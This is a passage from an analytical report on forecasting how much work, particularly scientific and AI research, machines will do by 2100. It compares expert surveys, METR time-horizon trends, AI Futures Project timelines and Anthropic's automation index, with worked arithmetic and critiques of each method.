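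The team then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a standard model of waiting times with two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. The chance that the wait ends at around time t is proportional to t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ). Adding up these chances from now until year t gives a cumulative curve F(t), which is that person's estimated chance that the milestone arrives within t years. Two adjustable numbers usually can't match three points exactly, so the curve passes close to the answers. The aggregate forecast is the average of everyone's curves:

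average F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, which can be far from the average of the dates people gave. Suppose one respondent expects a 50% chance within 10 years and another within 100, and both have the simplest gamma curve (k = 1). The average of their dates is 55 years, but the average of their curves reaches 50% after only 26, when the first person's curve is at about 84% and the second's is at about 16%. Answers of "never" make the published date later. The team entered them as 100 million years, so they add almost nothing to the average. If a tenth of respondents say "never", the others' curves have to average about 56% before the overall average reaches 50%.

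The phrasing of the question alone changed the forecast a lot. The chance of HLMI reached 50% after 17 years (2040) when respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, but after 34 years (2057) when they were given years and asked for probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

### The gap between tasks and occupations

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
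|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2024 figures come from an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published the survey behind them in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. Another team ran a similar survey in 2019, but its results don't fit into the series because the team reworded many of the questions (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022).

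If the HLMI dates are right, machines will probably be able to do every task by the middle of the century. The machine share, measured by capability, would then reach its ceiling about fifty years before 2100. The chance that machines could do every occupation by 2100 is below 50% if the 2023 survey's date for full automation is right, and just above 50% if the 2024 survey's date is right.

Full automation can come late even if the machine share is high, because a single occupation that machines can't do is enough to delay it. If machines could do everything except a few jobs that make up 2% of all work, their share by capability would be 98%, but full automation would still lie in the future. This doesn't explain the gap, however, because HLMI also requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and it is hard to see what work would then be left in any occupation.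 Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know what causes it. Their data allow partial tests of several explanations.

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), different people answered the two questions, so no individual had to hold both views. But the team randomly assigned the HLMI question to 1,714 people and the full automation question to 774, so the two groups should have had similar opinions on average. Chance could not plausibly produce such a large gap in the same direction four times in a row.

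Adoption might account for the extra decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) state that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. This contradicts the survey's instructions to consider feasibility and not adoption. Some respondents may still have made the same mistake, because "full automation of labour" sounds like something that has happened rather than something that could. AI Impacts could find out by adding a separate question about adoption.

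Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who dated full automation may have allowed for wars, economic collapse or a ban on AI. But the disruption would have to be very likely to explain the gap. Suppose respondents saw an 80% chance of HLMI by 2100 if science continued normally. To lower that to 50%, they would need to see a 37.5% chance of a disruption that prevents automation (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). In the same survey, respondents gave an average chance of 14% to 19%, depending on the wording, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Other disasters would add to this, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap.

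The respondents' own examples count against another possible explanation, that "intelligence" makes people think of mental work while "labour" also brings to mind plumbers and nurses. Before estimating when full automation would happen, each respondent named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues sorted the answers into O\*NET's categories. The most common was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the life, physical and social sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56.

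The order of the questions seems a better explanation. People asked to estimate a date for full automation had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an especially difficult occupation they had named themselves. Thinking about a particular job probably reminds people of everything it involves. The results fit this explanation, because respondents expected machines to be able to replace surgeons and AI researchers only after 2047, the date for HLMI, although both jobs consist of tasks. To confirm it, AI Impacts would have to ask some respondents about full automation without the earlier questions.

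The fitted curves may also exaggerate the gap. In the 2023 survey, the two milestones were only ten years apart at the 10% level (2027 and 2037), so most of the gap appears at higher probabilities. Respondents in the fixed-years group gave no probabilities for full automation beyond 2073, so the 2116 date depends partly on how the gamma curve extends past that year.

Another survey question gives some independent support for the earlier dates. The team asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. At a constant pace, the median area would get there in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. Most respondents said that progress had sped up, so 19 years should be an overestimate. The check is loose, because nobody knows how many areas have to reach human level before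 machines can do every task.

### Forecasts for research

The respondents expected research to be one of the last things machines would master. In 2023, they saw at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to do 33 of 39 listed tasks within ten years. Of the other six, five involved research:

- working out the equations that govern a virtual world
- replicating a published machine-learning study
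- running such a study and writing the paper
- proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal
- solving a long-standing mathematical problem

Expert forecasts of when machines could take over research occupations are unstable. Among respondents who got the fixed-probabilities version of the question, the typical predicted wait until machines could replace AI researchers fell by about 22 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys (95% confidence interval: 9 to 35 years). Respondents also skipped this question more often than any other, although 90% of those who saw it answered.

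The ranking already looks wrong for mathematics. One survey task is to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Respondents expected machines to do this later than HLMI, and so after 2047. Two of the seven problems are the subject of proofs from 2026, OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The survey task allows no human input after the problem is assigned, and outsiders can't confirm that either proof met this condition. If either did, the respondents' forecast was more than twenty years too late. This doesn't show that they are equally wrong about laboratory science, where no software can check the answer.

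For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They largely expected AI to develop from an assistant into an autonomous developer of AI, but disagreed about what would happen after that. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies were. The share of AI research that machines do in 2100 depends heavily on which group is right.

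### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Each month it surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry, along with members of the public and superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI).

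The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system is compared with how people performed in 2025, and may cost up to five times as much as human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expected the agreement in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

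The dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. To get the overall chance that it arrives by a given year, we multiply the chance under that condition by 80%, the chance that it arrives before 2100.

| By the year | Calculation | Approximate chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 0.8 × 0.25 | 20% |
| 2050 | 0.8 × 0.5 | 40% |
| 2065 | 0.8 × 0.75 | 60% |
| 2100 | 0.8 | 80% |

The medians put the chance of AGI by 2050 at roughly 40%, though someone who reads only the headline "AGI by 2050" could easily take it to be 50%. The 40% is approximate because multiplying two medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the products. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 50%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 90%, 30% and 50% respectively. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%, but the experts' own chances for 2050 are 86%, 24%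 and 25%, with a median of 25%. Other answers with the same two medians could give a figure above 40%. The institute could remove this uncertainty by multiplying each expert's two answers before taking the median.

LEAP's definition is closer to a machine share than either of the AI Impacts milestones, because it includes a percentage. If we treat the 80% as the chance of AGI, machines should be able to do at least 72% of today's tasks in non-physical occupations by 2100 on average (0.8 × 0.9), even if they could do none of them without AGI. If they could do half of them without it, the figure would be 82%. Both figures are for what machines could do, and the share they actually do could be much lower, since a company has little reason to use a system that costs five times as much as its staff. The definition also leaves out physical work, and therefore much of laboratory science and infrastructure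 maintenance.

#### Forecasts for science and working hours

The panel's forecasts on science are mostly about single events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the first three rounds, in 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Substantial help is a much lower bar than the one in the AI Impacts survey, and the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis appears to meet it. That doesn't necessarily make the forecast bad, since a 60% chance by 2040 allows for an early success. But we can learn little about the machine share from this or any other forecast of a single event.

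The forecast for working hours is closer to a share. AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports that the experts expect AI to be involved in 18% of US work hours by 2030, up from 4.1%. The article says that AI will "handle" these hours, which would be automation, but the figure is better read as assistance, as in the headline. Like the 5.7% that Bick and colleagues measured, it shows how long people use AI, not how much work AI does. We also can't extend the forecast to 2100, because if the share rose from 4.1% in 2025 to 18% in 2030 and kept growing at that rate, it would reach 79% in 2035 and pass 100% a year later.

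#### Forecasts about what panellists will say

AIgazine also repeats a misreading of another LEAP result when it says experts see a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute had described three scenarios and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that this is not the probability of rapid progress. An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. After readers raised the problem in the comments on its post *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected both the post and its report.

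The choice of scenarios may also have affected the answers. An online critique, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), objects that even the slowest scenario had AI at or close to AGI by the end of 2030, which left no suitable option for panellists who expected less progress.

The AGI question avoids the first mistake, because it asks for the probability of a single event, more than half of the panel agreeing that AGI exists. But that event depends on the panel's opinion. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and 22.3% said that AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). A further 43.7% expected it within five years. Cybernews used a looser definition, a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and its sample was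 small. Still, if researchers disagree about whether AGI exists today, the panel might take years to recognise it or declare it too early.

### Who answers

AI Impacts got a response from 15% of the researchers it contacted in 2023. Grace and colleagues compared random samples of people who did and did not respond. People working in industry were only 61% as common among those who responded as among those who did not. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part, but citation counts had no significant effect on the dates respondents gave for HLMI. However, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest.

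The response rate fell to 10% in the 2024 survey, and the analysis includes 1,580 people. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the sample, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names. These staff see unreleased models first, so including more of them might well make the forecast dates earlier, though they may also be inclined to believe in their employers' plans.

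Most respondents have no special knowledge of the question. In 2023, only 7.6% said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI might arrive, so committed believers or sceptics are unlikely to dominate the results. But the whole survey took a median of about 16 minutes, so the date for full automation, 93 years away, comes largely from people who had a minute or two to consider it.

A larger sample would make the average more precise without making experts more certain. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between LEAP's experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Even if the experts all agreed, their forecasts would still cover a wide range.

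### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet, but some shorter-term ones can. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reviewed a 2022 tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters answered 172 questions. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

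LEAP's panel may also have been too cautious about 2026. It forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best result at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos. That result already covered most of the rise that each group had expected by the end of the year.

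Experts in 2016 also seem to have been too optimistic about progress on individual tasks. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts included in both 2016 and 2023, respondents gave a later date for 15 in 2023. Forecast dates for HLMI moved earlier instead, slowly at first and then by 18 years between 2022 and 2024. If forecasts already reflected everything experts knew, nobody could predict the direction of the next revision. A long run of revisions in one direction would suggest that experts react too slowly, but the AI Impacts series has only four surveys, and the dates for full automation moved later before they moved earlier.

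One group with very short timelines, the participants in a survey of forecasts about AI progress in 2025, has done fairly well so far. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the typical participant as a junior AI professional. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. AI Futures Project's post *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Being right about benchmarks for a year is weak support for a date of 2030, since people with much longer timelines could have expected the same scores. Only the revenue result bears directly on adoption, and even these forecasters, who expected rapid progress, underestimated it.

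80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five types of expert forecast and finds that every group has shortened its timelines in recent years, but that none looks especially reliable. Sarma and colleagues also warn that too few forecasts have resolved to show how accurate the methods are. The short-range record suggests that a forecaster should give some extra weight to earlier dates for mathematics, where experts have recently expected slower progress than occurred, and perhaps for software. The record gives no basis for a similar adjustment for the last occupations to be automated or for physical work, because none of the forecasts that have come due tested those.

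## Projecting the share from trends in AI systems

Forecasters can also extend a trend in the AI systems themselves. They choose a quantity that has grown steadily, decide what value would count as a milestone, and calculate when the quantity would reach it at its present rate of growth. The arithmetic is easy, so most disagreements are about the rate, the milestone, or whether the quantity is closely related to real work.

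### From a 16-hour task to a year of work

The best-known trend is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced. METR gives AI agents a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each one takes a skilled person. For each AI system it then fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The curve can be written as:

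chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is one half), and b sets how sharply that chance falls as t increases.

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos in March 2026 and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. A milestone task of 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person, would be 125 times 16 hours, or about seven doublings.

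| Doubling time | Time for seven doublings | Date of a work-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 28 months | mid-2028 |
| 7 months | 49 months | spring 2030 |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. Growth has been faster since 2024, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. The original trend predicted a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. That is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours, so AI would reach it in spring 2027 at the faster rate and in early 2028 even at the slower one.

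If the starting value, the horizon in March 2026, was really 30% lower, the projected date would be only two to four months later. Requiring a higher success rate delays it more. At 80% success, the same model managed tasks of 3.1 hours, which leaves more than nine doublings and puts the date in spring 2029 or summer 2031.

The biggest uncertainty is whether the doubling time will stay constant. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take 21 months. If each takes 10% more, they take 38. Many forecasters expect the doubling time to shorten, because an AI system that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should also be able to do so over several months. A reader of Todd's post on the apparent acceleration objected that people don't develop this way, since a junior programmer who handles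 multi-week tasks well still can't lead a project that takes years.

### Why METR distrusts readings above 16 hours

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. To find the task length at which an AI system fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the system often fails. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Todd puts the longest at 30 hours. Once a system passes most of these long tasks, the result depends on a handful of failures.

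METR also knows less about how long these tasks take people. Most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts, only estimates, according to a January 2026 note by one of the original study's main authors (METR, 2026). Errors in these estimates tend to push up the 50% horizon of the best models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for this could lower the horizon by about 30%, though anything from no change to a 60% cut remains possible.

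The uncertainty was already large at shorter lengths. METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to more than 20. METR could extend the range it measures by adding longer tasks, but would have to pay experts to spend weeks on each one. In September 2026, METR's newest result was still the early Mythos one, so forecasters had to use other data to follow later models.

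### Why a time horizon is not a share of work

To turn a horizon into a machine share, a forecaster would need to know how long the tasks in a job are. The Mythos results (50% at 16 hours and 80% at 3.1 hours) imply that b is about 0.85. On that curve, the model would succeed at 91% of one-hour tasks but about 12% of month-long tasks. If every success counted as work done, the model would do 91% of the work in an office where every task takes an hour, and about 12% in one where every task takes a month.

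Whether an AI system can do a task depends as much on the type of work as on its length. Follow-up research by METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an AI system operates a computer by looking at the screen. If horizons double every four months, such tasks would be about two years behind. The January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

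METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions, software can score them, and the people METR timed had no more background than a new employee would. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result. Year-long projects usually involve colleagues and a manager, but none of METR's tasks do. If an AI system reached a three-year horizon, it would be unclear whether it could replace an employee who gets regular feedback or one who works alone.

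Even within METR's tasks, a 50% success rate doesn't mean that AI can take over half the work. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. Unless a company knows in advance which tasks the AI will always get right, someone has to check them all, as in the lawyer's case.

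Doubling an AI system's time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. METR's note points out that a system that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so people will take longer to help it each time. The note recommends measuring how much time people spend instructing the AI system, waiting for it, checking its output and doing the rest of the work themselves.

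### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, combines several trends in one model to forecast when AI will reach a series of milestones.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Roughly, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
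| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

All four milestones describe what AI would be capable of. A superhuman AI researcher could do almost all AI research, and top-expert-dominating AI could do almost all cognitive labour, but companies might still leave much of the work to people.

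The model's main variable is effective compute, the computing power used for training, adjusted for improvements in method. To predict when an automated coder will arrive, the group has to estimate how much effective compute one would need. At first it based this estimate only on the time horizon, but nobody knows what horizon an automated coder requires. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, lowered his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one (at 80% success) because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. According to METR's January note, a single parameter that sets how quickly the doublings get shorter or longer can move the date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

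Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other inputs, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers and the revenue of the leading AI company. A speed-up of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the gain, which is the speed-up minus 1. Kokotajlo assumed that AI made programmers twice as fast in August 2026, that the gain doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the projected date for an automated coder is May 2028.

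The starting value matters more here than for the time horizon. Kokotajlo's lower bound for the present speed-up is 1.04, from a METR study of programmers. If the projection starts there, the gain has to double almost nine times, which moves the date to spring 2030.

For revenue, the group relies on a past pattern of tenfold growth for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It then guesses how much the leading company would earn once it had an automated coder. Revenue is hard to fake because people don't pay for AI that is useless to them, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power the company sets aside for customers.

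From the automated coder onwards, the model simulates a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, becomes important then. The August version also accounts for the time needed to train each new AI model, which makes very fast progress less likely. The authors then adjusted the results using their own judgement.

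| Author | 10% chance of an automated coder by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three inputs gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, which he found striking. But he had chosen the parameters for all three, and the authors concede that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. The last column is the most informative for a projection to 2100. Even in a group known for early dates, one author gave a 10% chance that AI would not fully take over coding before October 2070.

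The forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with nothing such as government intervention slowing it down. The group stated this condition clearly only in August 2026, after finding that its members had interpreted the question in different ways. A forecast of what will actually happen also has to include the chance of a deliberate slowdown.

#### The update of 10 November 2026

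Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. They calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. All six now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

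| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their productivity | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation index | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Simple feedback model by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

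The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of these methods use the same few months of data from one company. The earliest date also depends on a few unusual simulation runs. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 by November. The group kept the model and discarded every run that didn't match METR's finding. The remaining runs may have been right all along, or the model may have the wrong structure. The group looked for the cause of the mismatch but reached no firm conclusion.

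Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" towards that target. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, since companies choose targets partly to motivate staff and attract investors. Still, Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that such statements are some evidence, because if nobody at the AI companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

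#### Revisions in both directions

The group's dates have moved several times, and not always towards the present.

| Published | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion has moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing *AI 2027* |
| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of coding about 3–5 years later than the old one did |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030 |
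| August 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo moves to November 2027, Lifland to January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: Lifland moves from about 2030 to 2027, and Kokotajlo, who had given even odds of one before 2029, also moves to 2027 |

The first revision comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The second, in December, lengthened the group's forecasts. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes this largely to the group now expecting AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Eleven months later, METR's assessment contradicted that assumption by suggesting that AI was speeding up research a great deal.

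Revisions in both directions suggest that the forecasters respond to evidence and don't simply defend a date. But Lifland's median moved by about three years in three months, largely because of one report, and another report could move it back.

### A one-time jump or a feedback loop

Anthropic's models may have improved faster since October 2025 because AI is speeding up AI research in a feedback loop. Or they may have made a single jump because of the size of Claude Mythos, as Todd suspected. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, the newsletter Scheme argues that METR's report can't distinguish between these explanations. If there was a single jump and the real speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5 times, Scheme expects superintelligence around 2030, not 2027.

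The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point. 80,000 Hours reports his calculation that, after allowing for a jump with Mythos, Anthropic's scores have risen only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part of its reasoning that Anthropic had left unredacted. That is true, but outsiders can't see the redacted evidence, so accepting his reply would mean giving up an objection they can check.

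An earlier acceleration suggests that AI progress could involve both a jump and a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures, the best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and for other models. The reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. But several other curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate. The fourth measure showed no acceleration.

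The next year's scores should be more informative, because the competing explanations predict different results. According to Globaia, Anthropic's models used to gain about 15 points a year on the company's version of the capabilities index and now gain about 29. If that pace holds, 2027 will bring about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. In the AI Futures model, a feedback loop would bring four to five years' worth.

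| Explanation | Gain in 2027 |
|---|---|
| One jump, then the old pace | about 15 points |
| One jump, then 1.4 times the old pace | about 21 points |
| Lasting doubling of the pace | about 29 points |
| Feedback loop | about 60–75 points |

One very large model could still produce a misleading result, so the test needs several models. If the gain in 2027 is close to 29 points, a superhuman AI researcher may still arrive, but there will be much less reason to expect runaway progress soon afterwards.

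### Growth in the amount of research labour

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that each year human research effort grows by less than 5%, while the cognitive labour AI can supply grows more than twentyfold, because companies run more chips and get more work out of each one. They argue that this could compress a century of technological progress into a few years.

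We can calculate a machine share directly from their comparison if we measure the share by the amount of labour. Suppose AI now supplies 1% as much research labour as people do. At these growth rates, the ratio of AI to human labour rises about nineteenfold each year.

| Years from the start | AI labour relative to human labour | AI's share of all research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1% |
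| 1 | 0.19 | 16% |
| 2 | 3.6 | 78% |
| 3 | 69 | 99% |

The starting point hardly affects the projection for 2100. Even if AI started with only a millionth as much labour as people supply, it would catch up in less than five years, or in about ten if its labour grew only fourfold a year. By this measure, the machine share would almost certainly be close to 100% long before 2100.

The result is much weaker evidence about who does the important work. It counts an hour of AI labour as equal to an hour of human research, which makes sense only for tasks that AI can do. If AI systems can search the literature but can't run an experiment, a million more of them would add an enormous amount of labour but very few experiments. The program that screened a billion compounds raised the same problem. AI's share of labour could reach 99% while people still did half the tasks on a fixed list and made most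 of the decisions.

### Forecasts that reached 2100

Before the recent acceleration, researchers at Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making organisation, published several forecasts that extended to 2100. All are about when a certain kind of AI will arrive, not what share of the work it will do.

| Forecast | Event | Even odds by | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2021) | AGI | after 2100 | about 20% |
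| Cotra (2020) | AI with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's | about 2050 | about 80% |
| Karnofsky (2021) | AI that automates scientific and technological progress | about 2060 | about two thirds |

Tom Davidson's method, semi-informative priors, by design uses almost no information about the technology. It treats each year since the field of AI began in 1956 as an attempt to build AGI, and each failure slightly lowers the estimated chance of success in the next year. If the chance in the first year was 1 in 300, it falls to 1 in 301 after one failure and to 1 in 364 after 64 failures, in 2020. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure over the next 80 years gives a 363/443 chance that every attempt fails, so the chance of AGI by 2100 is about 18%. Davidson also tried counting attempts by researchers' working years and by computing power, and arrived at about 20% overall.

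That figure now looks far too low as a forecast, since LEAP's experts give AGI an 80% chance before 2100. But Davidson meant it as a starting point for people who had not yet looked at the details, which have since changed a great deal. It is still an answer to the claim that AGI this century would be so extraordinary that nobody should take it seriously without overwhelming evidence.

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors method estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI system that could do what people do, using comparisons that ranged from the computation a brain does in one human lifetime to that in the whole of evolution. She then projected when someone could afford that much. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that her date was originally about 2050 and was later updated to about 2040. The method correctly focused on computing power, and its dates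 were earlier than those in the surveys of the time. The ten-year revision shows how much the date depended on assumptions about spending and the computing power required. Current forecasts by people who follow AI companies closely are mostly even earlier.

Holden Karnofsky's forecast comes closest to estimating the share of scientific work that machines could do. He estimated when AI could automate all the human activities that drive scientific and technological progress, and gave it a chance of more than 10% by 2036 and even odds by about 2060. The later date is surprisingly close to expert opinion, since LEAP's answers also imply even odds of AGI by about 2060, but it is more than thirty years later than the AI Futures group's. Karnofsky drew on both Cotra's and Davidson's work, so the three forecasts aren't independent evidence.

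In 2023, Davidson published a different model that forecasts something closer to a machine share. According to Astral Codex Ten, it predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do 100%. This is again a forecast of capability, since an AI system clever enough for plumbing would still need a robot body to do the work. It is also hard to check, because there is no agreed date at which AI passed 20%.

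### The level at which the share stops rising

Anthropic's automation index measures the actual share of work done by machines, so extending it seems the most direct way to project that share. Globaia lists the share of research that Claude led in each month from March to August 2026 as 1%, 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and 26%. A straight line through the first and last figures reaches 100% in November 2027. Todd, whom Zvi quotes, thinks the same data point to near-full automation by the end of 2027.

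The data are noisy. Anthropic found that Claude's ratings matched those of its staff exactly in 59% of cases and were within one level in 97%. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. Errors of one level matter because much of the 26% depends on whether a task counts as AL3 or AL4.

A more serious problem is that shares can't keep rising in a straight line. They usually follow an S-curve, which starts slowly, steepens and then levels off. The table below shows two S-curves drawn to match Anthropic's figures for June and August. One levels off at 50% and the other at 100%.

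| Month | Anthropic's figure | Curve that stops at 50% | Curve that stops at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| May 2026 | 12% | 9% | 10% |
| July 2026 | 22% | 20% | 19% |
| August 2026 | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| December 2026 | | 45% | 62% |
| December 2027 | | 50% | 99% |

Up to August, the curves differ by at most about one percentage point, which is far less than the noise. Small differences in the early data lead to very different ceilings, which is also why METR avoids fitting S-curves to its time horizons.

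A few more months of data would show whether Claude's share of Anthropic's research is heading for 50% or 100%. The data would not show whether it is heading for 97% or 100% until the share was close to those levels, and the difference matters because the last few tasks can determine how fast the whole project goes. Fields such as laboratory biology have no comparable index to extrapolate.

The ceiling on the share can also move between 2030 and 2100, for example if robots improve or a law reserves certain decisions for people. Trends in AI systems therefore help project what machines will be able to do over the next few years, especially in software and AI research. To project the share for 2100, a forecaster also has to estimate the ceiling separately, by asking which tasks will be hardest to automate and what it will be worth to have people do them.

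## Projecting the share with economic models

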